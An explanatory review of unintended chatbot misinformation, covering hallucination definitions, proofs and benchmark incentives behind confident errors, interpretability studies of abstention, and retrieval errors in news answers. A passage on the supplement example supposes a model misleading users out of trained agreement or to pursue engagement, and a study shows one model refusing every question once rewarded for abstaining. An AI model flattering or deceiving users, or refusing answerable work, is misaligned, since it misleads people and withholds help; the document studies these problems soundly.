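# Non-deliberate misinformation from chatbots and whether traditional fact-checking detects it

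## What is non-deliberate misinformation from a chatbot?

Today's chatbots, programs that answer questions in ordinary language, run on large language models that sometimes produce false or misleading answers without anyone involved intending to deceive. In February 2025, people who typed "bees in my computer" into Google could get an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the search results, stating that microscopic bees power computers. It cited an April Fool's post as if the post were factual. The journalist Alex Kidman got the answer in Australia (results seemed to vary by country), traced it to a post from 2021, and described the case on the site Alex Reviews Tech. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) uses the case as the starting point for a theory of such errors.

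Nobody in this chain was lying. The person who wrote the post was joking, Google wanted to offer a quick summary, and the person searching probably wanted an answer. Yet a false statement appeared with a citation at the top of the search results.

### Misinformation, disinformation and hallucination

Zeng and Brennen (2023), in *Misinformation*, found that definitions of misinformation vary across disciplines and sometimes conflict. The broad definition that Shao adopts works best for chatbots: misinformation is content that contradicts the best available evidence, whether the cause is ignorance, honest error or a wish to deceive. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, also leave out intent, but they include "misleading" as well as false information, so their definition covers true statements that give a wrong impression.

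Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive, but official definitions differ. eCampusOntario's *Disinformation*, a teaching text, quotes a British government definition that requires an intention to deceive and a UNESCO definition that requires only the potential for specific harm, whatever the motive. A harmful chatbot error could therefore count as disinformation under the UNESCO definition, but would count under the British one only if someone intended it to deceive.

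At least four parties could intend a chatbot's answer to deceive: the developer who built the model, the user who asked, the model itself, and any third party whose text the model repeats. Google warns in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that the summaries "can and will make mistakes", and it gives users no way to switch the feature off. The company therefore foresees errors in general without wanting any particular one, which bears on its responsibility but is not an intention to deceive. Users can also contribute to false answers innocently. Shao notes that vague or conflicting prompts make false answers more likely, and a person may ask a false-premise question (one that takes something untrue for granted) in good faith.

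A chatbot's error can be non-deliberate even if a third party meant to deceive. If a propaganda site publishes a false story and a chatbot repeats it in answer to an honest question, the site has spread disinformation and the chatbot has produced misinformation, even if the wording is the same.

It is hardest to tell whether a falsehood is deliberate when it comes from the model itself. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may have lacked accurate information and filled the gap with something plausible. It may have had mixed or negative evidence available but agreed with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may be pursuing an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief happens to serve. Only this last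 explanation would make the falsehood deliberate. The output is the same in all three cases, so distinguishing error from anything like lying requires experiments on the model.

*Hallucination* is the usual word for a plausible but false or invented statement from a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "plausible falsehoods", and Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes hallucination as stating false information as if it were true. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much researchers disagree about the word's meaning. In early research on text generation, it meant output that strayed from a source document. It later covered falsehoods about the world, with or without a source. The strictest definition covers only confident errors, so "I'm not sure, but maybe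 1912" does not count even when 1912 is wrong.

Kim and colleagues defend the strict reading because a confident error, unlike a hedged one, gives the reader no cue to check. They audited 91 conference papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it this way. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish confident errors from expressed uncertainty, and 4 reported doing so in their own work. Some researchers would rather replace the word with "fabrication" or "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that fill a gap in memory without intent to deceive. Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for errors that persist however they reword the question. If some rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The term comes from the mistake people make when they are asked how many animals of each kind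 Moses took on the ark and answer "two", although they know it was Noah.

The bees answer was not a hallucination in the older sense, because it followed its source. AOL's *How Google's malfunctioning AI risks ruining the internet* makes this point about similar answers from 2024, which it attributes to "sources that no human would endorse". Misinformation is therefore a wider category than hallucination, since a chatbot can produce it without inventing anything.

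### How a chat model is made and how it answers

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with code that uses them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and has it repeatedly predict the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The early guesses are close to random, but the training procedure keeps adjusting the weights to make good continuations more likely, and the predictions improve across millions of sentences. The weights remain after training. OpenAI stresses that the model keeps no copies of the text, but the company also removes duplicates to reduce the risk of the model repeating training data, which implies that the model can reproduce some passages.

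Usually several continuations are plausible ("right", "around", "back"), and the choice among them is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. This also makes a false answer hard to investigate afterwards, because a second person who asks the same question may never see it.

Pretraining produces a system that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through a second stage, post-training, which OpenAI describes as the step that brings human choice into the model. In the classic version, people compare or rate answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the chat model towards answers that score well. At first, only human data worked for this, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. As models improved, their output became usable too, and developers turned increasingly to model-generated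 text and automated feedback, which are far cheaper. Anthropic describes the same two stages for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, and lists text generated by other models among the training data. Human judgement therefore shapes the finished product indirectly, and ordinarily nobody reads an individual answer before the user does.

A model can answer questions using only what it learned in training. Anthropic tests this by asking its models factual questions on 41 subjects without letting them look anything up. It marks each response as right, wrong or an abstention, which means the model declined to answer or said it didn't know.

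The alternative is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents, usually web pages, for the model to read before it answers. In its guidance for website owners, Google explains that its ordinary search ranking selects the pages and its systems then use them to build a response that includes links. The model may also generate extra searches that the user doesn't see and base its answer partly on the results. For someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, these searches might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

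When a chatbot uses retrieval, its answers can also be judged on grounding, which is the degree to which the sources that an answer cites, or that the system supplied, support its statements. Grounding differs from truth, though the two are easy to confuse. The bees answer was false even though its source backed it, and an unsupported claim, meaning one that the cited source does not back, may still be true.

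### The kinds of error

The most obvious kind of error is an invented fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Chatbots make the same kind of error when they invent sources. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. All three titles were wrong, as were the years, since the dissertation dates from 2001. Shao mentions that made-up citations have also appeared in legal filings, including a court statement by a Stanford expert on misinformation who had used ChatGPT.

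An outdated fact, by contrast, used to be correct. Kim and colleagues point out that a model's training data stops at a cut-off date, and *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs* (Chen and Shu, 2023) had already listed the lack of up-to-date information among the main causes of hallucination. A model whose training text ends in March may still name as minister someone who resigned in April, and a person who checks the answer against an old web page will find it confirmed.

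Wrong attribution means crediting a real source or speaker with a claim they did not make. In 2024, AI Overview stated that Barack Obama was a Muslim, and AOL's article traces the error to a misreading of an academic book about religion in America. A reader who looks for the book will find it, but checking that it does not support the claim takes more work.

A chatbot can also repeat a rumour or joke that was already in circulation. Fortune (2024) reported that users noticed false and absurd answers soon after Google launched its AI Overview summaries in May 2024. According to an AOL article, advice to eat rocks came from the satirical site The Onion, and advice to put glue on pizza came from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. The summaries also included the false claim that no African country begins with the letter K, apparently drawn from a web discussion about ChatGPT making the same mistake.

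People can also mistake jokes for fact, so a chatbot's false source may be one that a human has endorsed. In 2020 the Welsh journalist Ben Black wrote an April Fool's story claiming that the town of Cwmbran had won a Guinness World Record for its density of roundabouts. Black labelled it a joke the next day, but a more prominent publication ran it as news and refused to take it down, according to TechSpot. Five years later AI Overview presented the story as fact, and Black told the BBC he was "shocked" and "worried", Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True* reported.

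The remaining kind of misinformation contains no false sentences. Suppose a user asks whether a supplement helps with anxiety, and the chatbot replies that most people who took it in a clinical trial felt calmer after eight weeks. That may be true, but if people who took a dummy pill felt just as much calmer and the chatbot leaves this out, the user comes away believing something false. Shi and colleagues call this *omission*. They distinguish it from *pragmatic distortion*, in which true statements mislead through framing or emphasis, and warn that technically true but misleading answers evade simple fact-checking. Of the 50 benchmarks (standard test sets) they surveyed, all covered fabrication, nine covered omission, and three touched on pragmatic distortion.

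### Does it matter that nobody meant it?

Shao infers that hallucinations are a distinct form of misinformation and need their own remedies. Research on human misinformation explains falsehoods by people's biases, motivated reasoning or wish to deceive. Fact-checking and "accuracy nudges", which remind people to think about truth before they share something, often presuppose a communicator who believes or wants something. On Shao's account, a language model has no beliefs or communicative goals, and its errors often lack an identifiable author whom anyone could challenge.

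Shao places hallucinations on a ring shaded by the amount of human agency. Deliberate deception, badly framed prompts and falsehoods caused by well-meant guardrails lie on the lower arc. Hallucinations lie at the top, because a user starts the exchange but the specific falsehood emerges from the system. Shao also describes hallucinations in terms of supply and demand. The supply side covers gaps in the training data, an opaque training process and weak checks on output, which Shao pictures as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes sometimes line up. The demand side covers how people receive the result. A fluent, authoritative tone may make false answers persuasive, though Shao calls this speculative and asks for evidence.

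The step about remedies is doubtful. A fact-checker can compare "bees power computers" with the evidence without knowing what anyone believed, and Shao's own definition of misinformation ignores intent. The speaker matters more when a checker decides which claims deserve attention or looks for someone to issue a correction. Shao seems to be right about those stages, since an answer on one user's screen has no public author. The idea of a distinct kind of misinformation fits invented facts and sources, which may have no earlier human claim behind them, but it fits the Cwmbran roundabouts case poorly, because a human newsroom and a machine made the same mistake about the same joke.

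Shi and colleagues instead define deception as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs in recipients, whatever process produces it, partly to avoid unresolved questions about machine minds. Someone who buys a useless supplement on a chatbot's advice is no better off if the model was guessing. An innocent explanation also did not spare Air Canada, which, as Shao notes, faced legal consequences after its chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares. Simion and Kelp (2026), in *On Conceptual Disinformation*, go further and remove intent from the definition of disinformation itself, giving the examples of sincere conspiracy theorists and black-box AI systems, which can spread it without aiming to mislead.

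Calling every misleading output "deception" blurs a distinction that Shi and colleagues rely on when they propose remedies. Better training signals may fix a model that guesses, while a model that misleads in pursuit of a goal needs constraints on its objectives. Judging outputs by their effect also requires knowing what readers came to believe, which is harder to establish than whether a sentence is false.

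Whether an answer counts as misinformation can depend on whether the term is defined by content or by effect on readers. The answer that bees power computers is plainly false, but it hardly counts by its effect, because presumably very few people believed it. The half-told account of the supplement trial counts by its effect but not by its content. No sentence in it contradicts the evidence, so a checker who goes through it claim by claim could pass every one.

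## Why does a model state falsehoods when it answers from memory?

Removing the internet's many mistakes from a model's training text would help, but it would not be enough to prevent falsehoods. In the 2025 preprint that supplied the invented birthdays, Kalai and colleagues proved that a model can learn only from true statements and still produce false ones. Nature published a revised version in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors were at OpenAI when the preprint appeared.

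Kalai and colleagues open their revised paper with a test from November 2025, in which they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the letters. The researchers try to explain why pretraining produces answers like these, and why so many remain after post-training, which could teach a model to abstain.

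### From writing statements to judging them

The proof that a model must make errors applies to models that are good at the pretraining task, which is to give every possible text roughly the probability with which it really occurs. A model can avoid errors by replying "I don't know" to everything or by only reciting true passages from its training text, but it would then do this task badly.

It works by comparing writing with a task that seems easier, telling valid texts from false ones. Take all the plausible texts on some subject and call the set of valid ones V and the set of false ones E. Now build a test. Half its items are valid texts, drawn as often as people actually write them, and half are false texts picked at random. A language model can serve as the classifier without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above 1/|E|,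 where |E| is the number of false texts, the item counts as "valid", and otherwise it counts as "false". Kalai and colleagues then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items the classifier gets wrong. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the share of real text above it.

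The factor of two comes from the false texts that the classifier accepts. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the classifier accepts a text only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore generates each of these falsehoods more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

The classifier can also reject valid texts when the model gives a low probability to texts that people really write. If the model is calibrated, it still puts about the right total probability on the region below the cut-off. Each valid text in that region has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so together they can have a probability of at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the region's probability must belong to false texts.

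For a birthday, |V|/|E| is about half a percentage point, because there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier misjudges 10% of the test, a calibrated model gives false answers at least about 19% of the time. If the subject has no pattern to learn and the classifier does little better than chance, nearly everything the model says about it will be false.

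The result requires δ to be small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave the texts above the cut-off too much total probability, scaling down their probabilities would improve its score on the training objective, so training should reduce them. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which show that it was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. They also argue that predicting one word at a time is not the cause of the errors, since the proof covers any system fitted to the distribution of language.

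### Facts that appear only once

The bound is of little use until one knows which facts are hard to classify. A model can recognise a misspelt word it has never seen because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen a stranger's birthday cannot infer it.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a pretrained model will get facts wrong by using the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. (Examples that only say "I don't know" don't count.) The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species recorded only once, then roughly a fifth of future sightings will probably be of species not yet in the notebook. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears just once, then about 20%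 of the birthdays that come up later will be missing from the data, and a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The number of birthdays that appear only once in the training data helps estimate how many are missing from it. The model may well have learned a birthday that appeared in only one obituary, and its errors are mainly about people whose obituaries weren't in the data. It is unlikely to get Einstein's birthday wrong because so many pages mention it.

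For a model trained on N examples, the exact theorem subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate: 2/364 (in the case of birthdays), (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, and δ. With a thousand examples, the second correction is larger than 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound. With a billion, it is about half a percentage point, so a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 19% for a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate of roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship.

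Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not stop a model from stating falsehoods. A model that imitates such text learns that people sometimes give a birthday and sometimes decline to, and it reproduces that mixture even for people it has no information about. The facts it is most likely to get wrong are also hard to check, because few pages state them.

### Weak representations and copied mistakes

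Some errors don't fit this account. Authors and publishers advertise books and articles in many places, so titles should have a low singleton rate, yet invented references are a well-known kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model causes these errors, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Their bound is consistent with this because it sets only a minimum error rate, but the singleton rate alone therefore can't predict which answers to distrust.

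Counting letters shows more clearly how a poor representation causes errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K), so its input doesn't show the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted 1, which it could do even if no document contained the answer.

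Models also pick up falsehoods from the human text they learn from. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tests for this with 817 questions, on subjects such as health and law, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. A model that imitates human text better will also imitate popular mistakes better. These models date from the GPT-3 era, before today's chatbots, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has since reduced errors of this sort, including conspiracy theories.

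Because people were already repeating a copied misconception, somebody may have refuted it, which is unlikely for an invented birthday.

### Why later training leaves errors in place

Post-training can stop imitation from leading to errors, because developers can reward a model for saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues accept that many such techniques work. They attribute the remaining errors to the tests developers use to compare models, which make these techniques look bad.

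Most benchmarks mark an answer as right or wrong and give nothing for an abstention. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers out of 10, and its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply but a 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations.

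Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, a wrong answer must lose 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so abstaining is better, and a guess with a 75% chance breaks even. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. Examiners have long used such penalties, for instance in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the rule, because under an unstated rule either a model that guesses often or one that often abstains could score higher.

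Results from two OpenAI models show how much the rule matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of them. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, which suggests that GPT-5-mini had scored lower mostly because it declined to answer so often.

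Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are derived from the published scores.

| Model | Correct without check | Wrong without check | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
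| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares about a leaderboard would leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score of all four models at every penalty. With no penalty, the gain was small and the procedure was different, because the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by not answering at all. They were badly overconfident even when the question stated the penalty for an error.

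The experiment is good evidence about what accuracy scores reward, but weaker evidence that the scores are why chatbots still hallucinate, because it did not observe developers choosing between models. Developers may have other reasons to avoid abstentions, such as customers who dislike them. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be, so a model that behaves well under a stated penalty may still guess in ordinary conversation.

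### What happens inside the model

If incentives explain much of the problem, we would expect some models to answer even when they contain a usable signal that they lack an answer. Researchers can look for this signal in a model's internal activity and change that activity to see whether the answer changes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. It found that the model declines to answer by default, because some features push it towards a refusal unless others, which become active for familiar names, suppress them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example in which the model names Michael Jordan's sport but declines to answer about Michael Batkin, an unknown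 person. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model stated fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

The mechanism can also misfire without interference. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that the model may recognise a name but lack the fact the user wants. The familiar name switches off the refusal, and the model makes up an answer. This could explain why a chatbot sometimes invents details about a fairly well-known person but declines to discuss an obscure one.

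A similar mechanism exists in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal directions that separate known from unknown names. They could make the chat model refuse questions about famous people by strengthening the "unknown" direction, or invent attributes for unknown people by strengthening the "known" one. They found these directions in the base model, before any chat training, so chat training seems to have reused a distinction learned in pretraining.

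A model can be familiar with an entity and still be wrong about it, though. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in Arabic the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering the recognition features worked on this false belief just as it did on true ones.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why a model that has a warning signal fails to act on it. They tested ten open models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion weights, on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. For each question, before the model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an abstention. The difference between these scores matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of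 cases.

The difference also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given one of each, it favoured answering more strongly for the answerable question 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. However, it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the model components responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to each one. They trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question while applying pressure to open or close them all, then kept the components whose gates resisted that pressure, a median of 5.2%. Components that promote an answer tend to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstention, which often act too late to reverse the decision to answer.

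Their interventions partly support this account. Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold cut wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but it raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Even a thousandfold boost left many wrongful answers. Amplifying the answer-promoting components had the opposite effect, and at tenfold strength wrongful abstentions almost vanished. However, removing the answer-promoting components also made models answer more often, because they lost much of their ability to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

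A small classifier that read only these components made the right choice 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did. Wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. So the models contained information that their answers did not reflect. However, the study covers only questions that nobody could answer from what is given or known, and two of its three question sets supply a passage to read. It doesn't show that a model has an equally good signal when it gets an ordinary fact such as a birthday wrong.

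### What it costs to reward "I don't know"

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, with a reward for abstaining on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. The researchers varied the reward for "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0.3.

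Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence exceeds the break-even point of (1 + r)/2, where r is the reward for abstaining. The table gives the percentages of correct / wrong / "I don't know" responses.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
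| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Both models responded to the incentive much as the grading argument predicts. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, abstaining was never better on average than guessing, and neither model abstained. When the reward was 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether. It had been right on fewer than half the questions before training, and refusing everything was an easy way to avoid losing points.

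Qwen still answered most questions after this training, but it got fewer right. Before the training, when the questions already offered "I don't know" as an option, it got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Training with the highest reward lowered these figures to 48.0% and 10.3%, so it lost about one correct answer for every wrong answer it avoided. About 82% of the answers it still gave were correct, compared with 71% before. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user. The test set had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

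Granite initially almost never answered "I don't know" to open-ended mathematics problems, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes shows. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it got 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 46% and 54% for the original model. Reinforcement learning without the extra step produced 66% right and 34% wrong, with no abstentions, so the abstaining model gave 31 fewer correct answers per hundred questions and only 8 fewer wrong ones.

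An easier way to reduce these falsehoods is to tell the model to abstain when it lacks sufficient evidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions, most of them with missing or contradictory evidence. Without special instructions, the models hallucinated on 30% to 50% of the questions. Telling them to abstain cut this to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo, though GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each also refused one of the ten answerable questions. Models don't always follow the instruction. For example, when Hintsanen removed all evidence from 100 TruthfulQA questions and told GPT-3.5-turbo to abstain, it still answered 38.

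### Is hallucination inevitable?

The theorems in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) are narrower than the paper's conclusion that hallucination-free language models are mathematically impossible. Several theorists have claimed that such models can never exist.

One proof that every model must hallucinate uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor introduced to compare infinite sets. The proof lists every possible model and every possible question, then defines the "true" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. But because these answers are constructed to contradict the models, the proof doesn't show that any model must be wrong about birthdays or capital cities. It also counts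 "I don't know" as a hallucination, because it defines whatever a model outputs for its matching question as incorrect.

Mohsin and colleagues also state that each model fails on infinitely many questions. The printed proof has a slip. Its formula for choosing which model to contradict is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k, so each model is contradicted only once. A list that repeats every model infinitely often would fix this, but the objections to the simpler version would still apply.

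Another proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a computer program will eventually stop. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. A model that must always answer "yes" or "no" will therefore be wrong infinitely often. The proof depends on this requirement. A system that runs the program for an hour, then says "it stops" if it has stopped and "I don't know" if it hasn't, will never give a wrong answer.

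Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator. Such a system can give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8 and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Their bound doesn't rule it out, because the bound applies to calibrated models and this system isn't calibrated in their sense, since it isn't designed to reproduce the distribution of human text. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they state that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain, but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

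The database is also a very poor chatbot, because a useful model has to answer questions that nobody listed in advance. To avoid errors on those questions, a model would have to identify which of its answers to withhold. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. The four leading models that scored lower on SimpleQA than they would have by abstaining on every question were free to abstain, but too often answered when they should have done so. Mistakes copied from the training text are even harder to withhold, because a model that has absorbed a misconception from thousands of pages may be more than 90% confident in it, which would meet even the strictest of the proposed thresholds.

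## Why do errors remain when the model can search the web?

A chatbot that can search the web can look up a stranger's birthday instead of guessing it, and can answer questions about events that happened after its training ended. But searching adds several steps between the question and the answer, and a mistake at any of them can produce a falsehood even when the right answer is online.

### From question to citation

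In February 2026, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) based a question in Hindi on the report and put it to six commercial chatbots, and one answered 10%.

A chatbot that searches the web first writes one or more queries, and it can fail at this step, called *query formulation*. It may search in English although the user wrote in Hindi, or leave out the detail that would lead to the right article. If the question contains a mistake, the query may repeat it.

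The search engine then fetches pages. Sometimes it finds nothing useful, perhaps because it hasn't indexed the article or because the publisher blocks the AI company's crawler, the program that collects pages. Suzgun and colleagues call this *retrieval failure*.

When a search returns several pages, the system has to choose among them. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the researchers' summary of the study, reports that the chatbot based its answer to the question about sailors on an English-language industry site that put the share at 10–12%. Relying on a page that covers the right topic but gives different details is *source divergence*.

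When the model writes its answer from the chosen pages, it may misread a page, attach a fact to the wrong person, drop a qualifier such as "proposed", or replace information on the page with something from its training. None of these errors occurred with the sailors, since 10% is a reasonable reading of 10–12%.

The last step is to attach citations, which can fail through *miscitation*, such as linking to a page that doesn't support the statement or to an address that doesn't exist. A link to the industry site would have supported the answer of 10%, so a user who followed it would have found nothing wrong.

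Suzgun and colleagues had three models classify all 1,497 errors in their test. Retrieval failure accounted for 38.8% and source divergence for 32.7%. Mistakes in composing the answer made up 19.3%, and in the remaining 9.2% the chatbot had found the right information but gave its answer in a form the scoring software couldn't read. Most errors therefore seem to arise before the model starts writing. The split is rough, though, because all three graders agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. They also had no category for a poor query, so the figures don't show whether a failed search was badly worded or the search engine was weak.

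Some of these errors weren't misinformation. The test counted these answers as wrong because they didn't match the article, but Suzgun and colleagues accept that they could be defensible as general knowledge. The 10–12% figure also covers a different scope and period from the BBC's 7%.

### Six chatbots and the day's news

Each day for 14 days, software collected the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC services: US and Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions per service, each with five options, about details such as a figure, a quotation or a place. Six chatbots answered the resulting 2,100 questions, giving 12,600 answers in total.

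| Chatbot | Correct | Responses with a link | Responses citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on questions it had written itself, but its lead was less than one point, and Suzgun and colleagues warn against reading much into it. The overall level of the scores matters more than the ranking. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test based on weekly news quizzes, the best retrieval systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024.

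Search accounts for much of this accuracy. When Suzgun and colleagues turned it off for the US and Canada questions, scores fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. They stayed well above the 20% expected from random guessing because many stories were new developments in situations already covered in the models' training data.

Real users don't usually give a chatbot five answers to choose from. On one day in April 2026, the researchers put the same questions to the chatbots with and without answer options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 71% without. The drop was smallest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 11 points, and largest for GPT-4o-mini, at 22. Three models graded the free-text answers and all agreed on 94.7% of them, but no human checked their grades. The 71% figure is probably closer to the accuracy users get in ordinary use, but it may still be too high because the questions stated the date and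 were precisely worded, and the BBC's reporting is easier to find than most.

### Different languages, different sources

All six chatbots scored lowest in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. Scores in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were close to those in English, so the models' strength in English doesn't fully explain the low Hindi scores.

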